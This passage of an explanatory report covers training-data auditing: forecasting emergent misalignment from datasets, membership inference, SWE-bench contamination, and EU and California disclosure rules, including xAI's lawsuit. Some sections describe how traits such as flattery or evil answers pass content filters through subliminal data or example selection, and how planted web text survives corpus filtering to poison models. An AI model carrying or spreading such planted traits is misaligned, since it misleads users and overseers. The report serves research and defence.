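Its main advantage is speed. For the panda data, a forecast for Qwen3-14B took about 7 minutes of processor time, compared with 42 for training. But a developer could train a model this small and see the actual result. The time saved would matter more for a very large model. Nobody outside the company that owns a closed model can run the method on it, because the method needs access to the model's internal activity.

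Li and colleagues also used the untrained model's activity to predict which questions would draw misbehaviour. They measured how close 822 user questions were to the average of the training data. After training on insecure code or bad advice, models gave more evil answers to the closer questions. The average correlation between a question's distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before training, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

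That correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which hide much of the variation between individual questions. The method also can't show whether a dataset is dangerous, because even a collection of good recipes has an average that some questions are closer to than others. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question sometimes greatly changed how evil the answer was, and distance didn't predict these changes.

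### Why a filter can pass every example

Content filters usually judge one document at a time, while a model learns from what thousands of documents have in common. Suppose each example pushes a model by 1 unit in a direction of its own, and by 0.02 units towards flattery. Within a single example, the push towards flattery is a fiftieth of the rest, and no reader would notice it. But pushes in random directions mostly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of examples. After 10,000 examples:

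| | Each example | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 1 | √10,000 × 1 = 100 |
| Towards flattery | 0.02 | 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 |

Real training is more complicated because each step changes the effect of the next. Still, this is roughly why a weak but consistent pattern can matter more than a strong one that appears once.

Ye and colleagues' collection includes a direct test of filtering. For one group of datasets, a teacher model instructed to hold one of the eight traits gave short answers to ordinary questions. A filter removed every answer that contained a forbidden word. GPT-5-mini then rated each remaining answer three times for any sign of the trait, including subliminal ones, and the researchers kept only answers with an average rating of zero. Of 2,048 datasets made from these answers, 1,634 still passed the test for producing the behaviour. Even allowing for that test's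 low threshold, the filtering worked poorly.

Another method in the same study didn't need a teacher to write anything. It took 50,000 examples from Tülu 3's data and measured how much more likely each response became when a model had instructions to hold the trait:

**score = [log p(response, with instructions) − log p(response, without)] / number of tokens**

It kept the 150 highest-scoring examples for each behaviour. This worked for only four of the eight, so selection alone is a weak method here. But where it worked, every example came from a respectable public dataset, and only the choice of examples had changed.

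A filter that checks content can also fail because the same content can have different effects. In Betley's experiment, insecure code was harmful without an explanation and harmless with one, so a filter that deleted all insecure code would have removed the harmless examples too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar problem. A difference in length between good and bad responses largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned, cure it, and make it misaligned again.

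The effect of a dataset also depends on what the model learned earlier. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that when models are fine-tuned in two stages, the first stage can make what they learn in the second spread to more situations, even when the two stages teach different behaviours. A developer could therefore approve two datasets separately and still be surprised by how a model behaves after training on one and then the other.

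### A short training run as a forecast

Since the data alone doesn't settle the outcome, a developer can fine-tune a model and measure a trait on the subject of the training data, then estimate how far it has spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on bad advice about medicine or extreme sports, with many different settings. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a single line:

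**Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)**

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The researchers find a and b from earlier training runs. Suppose a were −0.5 and b were 0.6. A model that gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would then score −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 on home repairs, which converts back to 54% unsafe answers.

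For medicine and home repairs, the line fitted the results very well (R² = 0.97). It predicted models left out of the fitting less well, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that, for unsafe advice, changing only a model's last three layers made b smaller than changing only the first three, so a model could learn the narrow behaviour with less effect on other subjects.

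This gives a developer a warning from just one test, but only for traits and subjects that someone has already measured. Few people who fine-tuned a model on bird names, for example, would think to ask it what year it is.

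## Auditing a model whose training data is undisclosed

Nearly every method so far requires someone to have the training data, and for the most widely used chatbots only the developer does. Ai2's *Dolma* (2024) lists what OpenAI disclosed about the pretraining data for GPT-4. The text came from the internet and third-party providers. Most of it was in English, and most dated from before September 2021. OpenAI had filtered out erotic content, and a tiny fraction of the data came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. OpenAI did not disclose the total size or anything about personal data.

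Outsiders who cannot see a model's training data look for traces of it in the model's outputs, or study a public corpus that they hope is similar.

### Testing whether a text was in the corpus

Membership inference means judging from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training corpus. A novelist might want to know this about her book, or a patient about his medical records. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so the model usually predicts that text slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on.

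A high probability isn't enough by itself, because any language model finds "Happy birthday to you" easy to predict. The basic test therefore compares the model with a second one, called the reference model:

**score = average log p (tested model) − average log p (reference model)**

Here p is the probability that each model gives to each actual token. Suppose the text is "Nurse Odile hates geraniums" and each word is one token. With logarithms to base 2, the numbers might be:

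| Token | Tested model: p | log p | Reference model: p | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1/16 | −4 | 1/16 | −4 |
| Odile | 1/32 | −5 | 1/256 | −8 |
| hates | 1/8 | −3 | 1/16 | −4 |
| geraniums | 1/16 | −4 | 1/256 | −8 |
| Average | | −4 | | −6 |

The score is −4 − (−6) = 2, so the tested model assigned the tokens about four times the probability that the other model did, on average. "Happy birthday to you" would score close to 0, because both models predict it well. The auditor picks a threshold and concludes that any text that scores above it was in the corpus.

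In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried this test and four others on models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, so they could check the answers. They measured success by AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a random text from the corpus scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and almost every result was below 0.6, except on computer code. The models had been trained on a huge amount of text and had seen each document only about once, so a single document left little trace.

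Common phrases make it even harder to tell training text from outside text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles held out of the Pile also occurred somewhere in the Pile, as did 76.9% of those in held-out code. The tests can therefore flag a text that the model never trained on. A small edit can also make them miss one that it did train on. After Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in a document from the corpus, the tests flagged it even less often than text that was actually from outside the corpus, although the document kept nearly all of its information.

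Earlier studies had reported better results, but they had compared articles from before the model's training with articles published afterwards. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia, the AUC of the reference test rose from 0.58 to 0.80 for the largest model they tested. New articles mention people and events that were not in the training data, so the model predicts them poorly. An auditor who sets the threshold using new articles will tend to flag old articles whether or not they were in the corpus. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that a well-known test, Min-K%, was distinguishing texts by time period rather than by membership. New text can also cause false positives. If the reference model is older than the tested one, an article about a recent event will score high because the reference model's training data did not cover the event.

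More computing power improves membership inference only a little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters to compare how models score a text with and without having trained on it. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, and no outsider could afford to do this for a commercial chatbot. Repetition made more difference, as training one model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

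*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. It ran them on OLMo 2, using texts from inside and outside the corpus that were matched for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. Two methods tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them was among the simplest tested, and compares how badly the model predicts a text with the text's compressed size. Results varied widely by kind of text. Among the more effective methods, the mean AUC was 0.88 for GSM8K's maths problems and 0.50 for academic papers. When the texts were no longer matched, a method's AUC could rise by as much as 0.42 or fall by as much as 0.31, so a careless comparison can make a method look much better or worse than it is.

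### A framework with controlled error rates

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, dated 20 November, try to limit how often an audit makes a false accusation. The auditor needs quite a lot:

- the probability that the model gives to each token of any text (and, for one of the scores, to every possible next token);
- a small set of documents known to be in or out of the training data, perhaps with the developer's help;
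- more documents known to be out of it, for comparison;
- for fine-tuning data, access to the model as it was before fine-tuning.

The method splits long documents into chunks, because a model may have memorised only a few passages:

1. Compute several scores for each chunk, such as how well the model predicts the whole chunk and how well it predicts the most surprising tokens.
2. Combine these scores into one number, using weights fitted to the documents whose status is known.
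3. Compare that number with the numbers for chunks from outside the corpus. The chunk's p-value is roughly the share of outside chunks that score at least as high.
4. Combine the p-values of all the chunks into a score for the document.
5. Compare the document's score with those of other outside documents, which gives a p-value for the whole document.

The fourth step uses a formula called the Cauchy combination:

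**document score = average of cot(π × p) over the chunks**

The cotangent is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 32 when p is 0.01. Suppose a paper has eight chunks, seven with a p-value of 0.5 and one with 0.01. The average p-value is an unremarkable 0.44, but the document score is 32 / 8 = 4. If the chunks were independent, only about 8% of outside documents would score that high. One memorised passage can therefore make a paper stand out, although another chunk with a p-value of 0.99 would exactly cancel its effect on the score.

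An auditor with a whole collection, such as a publisher's journals, can ask two further questions. One is whether the collection's scores differ overall from those of outside documents. The other is which documents to name. For this, Niu and colleagues sort the m documents by p-value and find the last rank r that satisfies

**p-value at rank r ≤ q × r / m**

They name every document up to that rank. If q is 10%, then on average at most 10% of the named documents should be false positives. For example, they can name five documents out of 100 only if the fifth-lowest p-value is at most 0.005.

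They tried the framework on models whose training data they knew. The last two rows are for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of which were in the training data:

| | Scientific papers | Synthetic web text | Medical questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-2.8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Training audited | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, ten passes | Fine-tuning, two passes |
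| AUC for one document | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Collections flagged | 75–100% | 97–100% | 100% |
| Training documents named | Under 10% | Under a third | About 75% |

Simply measuring how well the model predicted the text gave an AUC of 0.53 on the papers, so the framework is a real improvement. In the main experiments, fewer than 10% of the documents it identified as training data were false positives. But a publisher could have good evidence that a company used its journals and still be able to identify only a few of the papers used.

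The error control works only if the comparison documents resemble the suspect documents that were not in the training data. When Niu and colleagues used more long answers for comparison in the medical test, false accusations rose above 10% in one condition. For a closed model, they suggest using text published after its release as the outside documents, and old Wikipedia articles and popular public corpora as likely training data. This brings back the problem with dates, because the fitted weights could end up separating old text from new instead of training data from other text. They leave correcting for such differences to future work.

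Many closed chatbots don't provide token probabilities. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) instead tested whether models could reconstruct text, and identified some documents in commercial models' training data this way. It warns that the method probably works only on large, capable chatbots, and that it is unclear how closely the memorised data matches the document.

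### Evidence that would stand up better

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can know the false-positive rate of a membership inference test on a closed model. To measure it, an auditor would have to retrain the model without the text in question and see how often the test still flagged that text.

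In one thought experiment, J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Showing that a model predicts the published version better than the Leo Osborne version would not prove that it trained on the book. A model trained on Wikipedia, and on no text from the books, would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because the name spread across the web after the book was published.

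Zhang and colleagues consider three other kinds of evidence sound: the model's reproduction of a long, unusual passage; a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording; and a canary, which is a random string that a publisher hides in a web page. If the publisher drew the string at random from 1,000 possibilities, a model that wasn't trained on it has at most a 10 / 1,000 = 1% chance of ranking it among the ten most likely. This is a valid limit on the rate of false positives, but watermarks and canaries only work for text that contained them before the developer collected it.

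A searchable index would make most of this unnecessary, because the novelist could search for her sentences, though not for paraphrases of them. A list of sources would be much less useful, since the entry "arXiv" doesn't show whether a filter removed a particular paper. Aggregate statistics don't provide information about individual documents.

### Studying a different corpus

If a closed chatbot calls every nurse "she", a researcher without access to its training data can instead count how often nurses are called "she" in a public corpus such as C4 or the Pile. Finding the same skew there doesn't show that pretraining caused the bias, because most large collections of English text probably share this stereotype. The match would be likely even if the cause were a skewed reward during fine-tuning.

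The share of documents that Elazar and colleagues' classifier flagged as toxic also varied widely among public corpora, so an estimate for a closed model depends heavily on which corpus the researcher chooses. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) compared four open corpora and found that estimates carried over well between the Pile and C4, but that Dolma was hard to estimate from the others. Nobody outside the company that trained a closed model knows whether its corpus is more like C4 or Dolma. C4 also dates from April 2019, more than two years before GPT-4's data ends.

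A substitute corpus is more useful for confirming that a model has memorised a passage than for ruling it out. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes an attack that made ChatGPT output passages of its training data. To identify those passages, the researchers combined the Pile, Dolma, RefinedWeb and RedPajama into one searchable collection. If a long, unusual passage appears in both the collection and ChatGPT's output, ChatGPT has almost certainly memorised it. The lack of a match is weak evidence against memorisation, since ChatGPT may have learned the passage from data outside the collection.

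A dated list of sources, which is roughly what a statutory summary might provide, would help researchers choose a better substitute for the undisclosed data, but it wouldn't show what the developer's filters removed. Aggregate statistics could replace the substitute if the developer had counted what the audit needs. Neither would reveal a skewed reward, because detecting one requires checkpoints and access to the scorer.

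### Benchmarks that models have already seen

Developers of closed models publish benchmark scores, but outsiders can't search those models' training data for the test questions the way Elazar and colleagues searched open corpora.

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of models' programming ability. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Each task gives the model a real bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check the model's solution. OpenAI, which released this version in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: some tests reject correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. The bug reports, repairs and release notes are all public, and many AI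 developers train on such code.

OpenAI first noticed the second problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task never clearly asked for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the option might have been added to the Django software "around 4.1 or 4.2", and it was in fact new in 4.1. A programmer who had used later versions might remember this too, but the score is supposed to measure problem-solving.

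To see how common this was, the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to draw them out, and another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

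For the other fault, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could pass those only by having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them would score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so there was little room left to improve without having seen the answers.

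OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had seen or how much this raised its score, so nobody can use its account to correct the old scores. Questioning a model can't prove that a task was absent from its training data, because training on a solution may help a model that can't recite it. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

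A list of sources that included GitHub, where these projects keep their code, would have shown that exposure was possible, but it wouldn't have identified the affected tasks. With an index of each model's corpus, anyone could have searched for all 500 repairs, though not for reworded discussions of them. Measuring how much the exposure raised the score would require full access and retraining without the solutions. Comparing a model's scores on seen and unseen tasks takes fewer resources, but the result is misleading if the seen tasks are also easier. Disclosing the training data would not have fixed the faulty tests.

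### Planted text

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a corpus for text that someone put on the web in order to influence future models. In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such text would survive the steps between a web page and a training corpus. They left live websites alone and inserted test passages into archived pages, which they then processed with the same kind of filters that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. For a million pages, their rates work out like this:

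| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a place where outsiders can add text | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The added text survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% | 1,340 |

The overall rate of 0.13% is the chance for a page picked at random, not the share of any real corpus that is planted. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

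Most of the loss came from filters that would have removed the page anyway. Rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and quality filters kept 47.1% of what remained. Pages with ordinary text from visitors survived filtering at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a planted sentence on a good page is kept with the rest of the text.

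When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the pages, 65.3% of planted claims written in ordinary prose survived, compared with about 1% of random character strings. The canaries that some publishers rely on are also random strings, so a developer may have trained a model on a rewritten copy of a page even if the model shows no trace of the page's canary.

These estimates cover one set of filters and one archive. Commercial developers may crawl and filter differently, and some websites probably block unwanted text in ways that an archived page doesn't show.

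A list of sources would not have revealed planted text, because it would include the same websites with or without that text, and aggregate statistics would barely change. An index helps people who already suspect a particular claim. Child-protection organisations had a list of abuse images to search for in LAION-5B, but nobody has a similar list of planted claims. With full access, including the date the developer collected each page, researchers could compare copies from different dates and examine passages that outsiders had added in between. They might still not recognise a false claim, and Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use published filters to work out what gets through.

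## What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 now require developers to publish a description of their training data. Before these laws, disclosure was mostly voluntary, as with datasheets, and the largest companies were disclosing less each year. Hugging Face pointed out in 2023 that Google had published the scripts for C4 in 2019 but described the training data for its PaLM 2 model in a single sentence in 2023. Meta described Llama 2's data in one paragraph, after a copyright lawsuit had cited the book collection it used for the first Llama.

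### The European summary

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which include those behind all the leading chatbots. Their developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, even if the model is open-weight. It has to cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what goes in it:

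| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| All text | Languages, latest collection date, and size in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | The name of each large one and a link to it, and a general description of the others |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
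| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of website, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that wrote it, by name if they are on the market |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Developers must also describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

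To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. The size ranges are also so broad that Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be in the same range as a corpus of 2 billion tokens.

A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. If a developer built a corpus the size of Olmo 3's entirely from public datasets, the threshold would be 177 billion tokens. That is more than Olmo 3's whole midtraining stage, so the developer wouldn't have to name any dataset from midtraining or post-training.

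Common Crawl also counts as a public dataset. A developer that gets its web pages there, instead of running its own crawler, has to name and link to Common Crawl but doesn't have to list any websites. Readers could work out the websites if they knew which of Common Crawl's dated releases the developer had used.

The duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the duty began, and may leave gaps in these summaries if they explain why they can't fill them. If developers train a model further on new data, they must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

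### What developers have published

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found that as of January 2026 the largest developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not yet published summaries. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on up to 242 points, such as whether the developer had named its crawler. Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, got 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

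Most of the large companies published summaries around the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps a list. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the 46, although OpenAI had published a summary for its sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna. These are some of the grades:

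| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. The image generator Bria 3.2 got a B+ and an A+, but Bria trained it only on licensed data, and the template requires developers to disclose very little about such data.

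The large developers' summaries are vague about the details that would be most useful. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, as of 7 August:

- most developers named Common Crawl without specifying which release they had used;
- none listed the websites that its own crawler had visited;
- Google covered broad families of models with one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that often differed in important ways;
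- Anthropic gave an end date only for "some data";
- Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, which leaves open whether it did;
- xAI did not mention child sexual abuse material in the section on removing illegal content.

The last omission matters because such images got into LAION-5B despite a filter. The form has a section for describing such filtering, though the omission doesn't prove that xAI failed to filter these images.

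The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies, including some that had published no summary, had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

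The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. A developer that left out an embarrassing source might therefore go undetected unless a lawsuit or leak exposed the omission.

### California's twelve topics

Assembly Bill 2013 became law in September 2024. California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The first deadline was 1 January 2026. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, including free ones, and applies to companies that fine-tune someone else's model. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics:

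1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the data serves the system's purpose;
3. how many data points there are, as a range or estimate if necessary;
4. what kinds of data they are;
5. whether any of the data is protected by intellectual property rights, or all of it is in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it;
7. whether it includes personal information;
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information;
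9. whether the developer cleaned or processed it, and why;
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used it;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft in the national airspace, and military or national security systems available only to a federal entity. It makes no exception for small companies or open-weight models. It sets no penalties, though Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) notes that the state could enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

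California has no template, and its law doesn't require developers to list websites or name the models that generated synthetic text, but the law does cover every kind of data cleaning. The EU template's section on removing content covers only illegal material and explicitly excludes data selection meant to improve the model. Under the EU rules, a developer that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its "general approach" to choosing that part, which could take a single sentence.

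OpenAI published one disclosure for all its systems. According to Popular AI, the company groups its training data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. These categories could describe the training data of almost any leading chatbot. xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups.

### How far a summary helps

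Even a carefully completed summary would be of limited use for the tasks in the earlier sections:

| Task | What a good summary provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a bias | Languages, main public datasets, models that wrote synthetic text | The text, counts of words or people, and the mix of sources |
| Checking a filter | A general description of the measures, and the reason for cleaning | The removed documents, the threshold and the error rates |
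| Debugging a behaviour | Collection dates, and whether the developer used synthetic data or human feedback | Individual examples, rewards and checkpoints |

For an auditor investigating why a chatbot calls every nurse "she", the most useful entry in the summary is probably the list of models that generated the synthetic data. The auditor could test whether those models do the same. A match would suggest that the synthetic data contributed to the bias, but wouldn't prove it. The Commission hopes that summaries will help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data. Developers have to describe the data's regional or demographic characteristics only if that information is relevant and easy to obtain, and a statement that the text is mostly American wouldn't show how it refers to nurses.

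The European form does not cover filters against dangerous biology, because virology papers are legal. A developer could cite such a filter as a reason for releasing a model's weights without mentioning it in the summary. OpenAI described its biology filter for gpt-oss in only a few words, and the AI Accountability Lab lists gpt-oss among the models with no summary.

The required summaries help least with debugging. The answers that taught Tülu 3 to avoid questions about the iPhone 13 were a few of about 940,000 training examples, and no summary would include them. OpenAI's Nerdy reward, which favoured mentions of goblins, would appear at most as a note that the company had used feedback from an AI model.

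The summaries are more useful for choosing a substitute corpus, or comparison texts for a membership inference test, because both should come from the same period as the training data. The missing release names therefore matter a great deal, and a developer could add them in a few minutes.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argues that a description of its data sources is a trade secret, because even a partial account could show competitors which data to collect, and that forcing the company to reveal it amounts to taking private property without compensation. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that it violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak.

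The free-speech argument depends largely on what kind of speech a data summary is. American courts usually give governments more freedom to require factual information about a product than to require other speech. xAI wants the court to apply "strict scrutiny", under which California would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. California replies that the summaries are ordinary product information that helps people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. It also says that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

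Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech, applied a less demanding test, and found that xAI was unlikely to win. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, he rejected the trade-secret argument because xAI had made only general claims and gave no evidence that disclosure would expose unique datasets, particular sizes or special processes.

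xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that this free-speech organisation filed in the case. It took the side of disclosure, on the grounds that a few large companies control the information about systems that more and more people use online. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law while the case continues, so even a decision would not settle the constitutional questions.

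xAI's worry about competitors is not absurd. Ai2 had to train many small models to find a good mixture for Olmo 3, and another company would save work by copying the proportions. But neither law requires a developer to publish its exact mix, and a competitor learns little from "publicly available internet data". California's defence also has a cost. The more the state relies on how little the law requires, the harder it may be to demand a list of websites later.

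### Orr's objection

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), Will Orr accepts that current disclosures are vague, but his main complaint is that even a more detailed list of a dataset's contents would leave out why the developer chose them. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these find new pages or prioritize them. Such decisions can skew a corpus, as they do at Common Crawl. Orr also argues that people build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, and that documentation written afterwards makes those decisions look orderly and inevitable.

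Olmo 3 supports part of Orr's argument. A reader who saw only the final list of web pages would not know that the developers had defined "quality" as resemblance to chatbot conversations and a Reddit forum, and so could not object to that definition. But developers' reasons for choosing data matter more for holding them responsible than for explaining a model. Two models trained in the same way on the same text will behave much the same, whatever their developers intended. Murray and colleagues found out, by reading and changing training examples, why Tülu 3 denied true facts about inventors. They didn't need a record of why anyone had included those examples. California's law already requires developers to give a reason for cleaning the data, which is a small step towards what Orr wants.

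*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes a related criticism, describing a "specification gap" between the goals of transparency laws and the disclosures they require. The European summary, for example, is supposed to serve copyright holders, privacy, non-discrimination, research and competition all at once. A domain list would help a newspaper find out whether a developer copied its site, but it would do little for a bias audit.

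The main argument for keeping the summaries is that nothing better exists. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), by the three researchers who graded the first summaries, calls them "our best chance" to see what goes into the leading models, despite the template's faults. It also points out that small open-source teams have written good summaries, so the work can't be too much for a company the size of Google. This answers the objection that the summaries take too much effort, but small open-source teams also have less to hide than large companies do.

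### Why developers keep their data secret

Competition is one reason developers share little about their training data. Another is the threat of litigation, which *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes that developers commonly cite. Developers with the most doubtful sources therefore have the most to gain from a vague summary. Orr reports that Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, found in December 2025 that training data was still among the most opaque subjects, especially how companies acquire it and what it is like.

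Privacy and security justify withholding the data itself more than they justify withholding a description of it. Publishing a corpus or the details of its filters could expose personal data or help attackers, but naming the Common Crawl release a developer used would not.

### Answers without publication

A developer could also let people ask about the data, or inspect it in confidence, without publishing it. The Commission recommends that if a website isn't on the published list, its owner should be able to ask the developer whether it scraped the site and used it for training. This is voluntary, and the owner has to trust the answer.

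*MILD*, a proposal sent to the US standards agency NIST, would have developers share a fingerprint of every item in the training data. A photographer could then compute the fingerprint of a picture and look for a match, though this would miss edited or resized copies. The method also can't measure patterns across the whole corpus, such as how often nurses are women.

Approved researchers could investigate such questions if they had access to the training data. The makers of ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus, share the full data on request, depending on what the research needs. An auditor with similar access to a closed model's data could publish counts of the pronouns used for nurses, or a filter's error rate on a sample of removed documents, without releasing any of the text. To debug a strange behaviour, the auditor would also need the post-training examples, the rewards and some checkpoints.

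The EU's AI Office can already demand technical documentation and other compliance materials from developers, and fine those that refuse or give misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* But these documents have the same weakness as datasheets, so an auditor would also need to search the data itself.

Confidential access for auditors would address most concerns about competitors, privacy and attackers, as long as the auditors can keep the information private. It would do less about lawsuits, because a company that fears how a court might judge its data sources has little reason to let an auditor examine them. Access would therefore probably have to be compulsory, or come with rules about whether copyright holders could use the findings in court.
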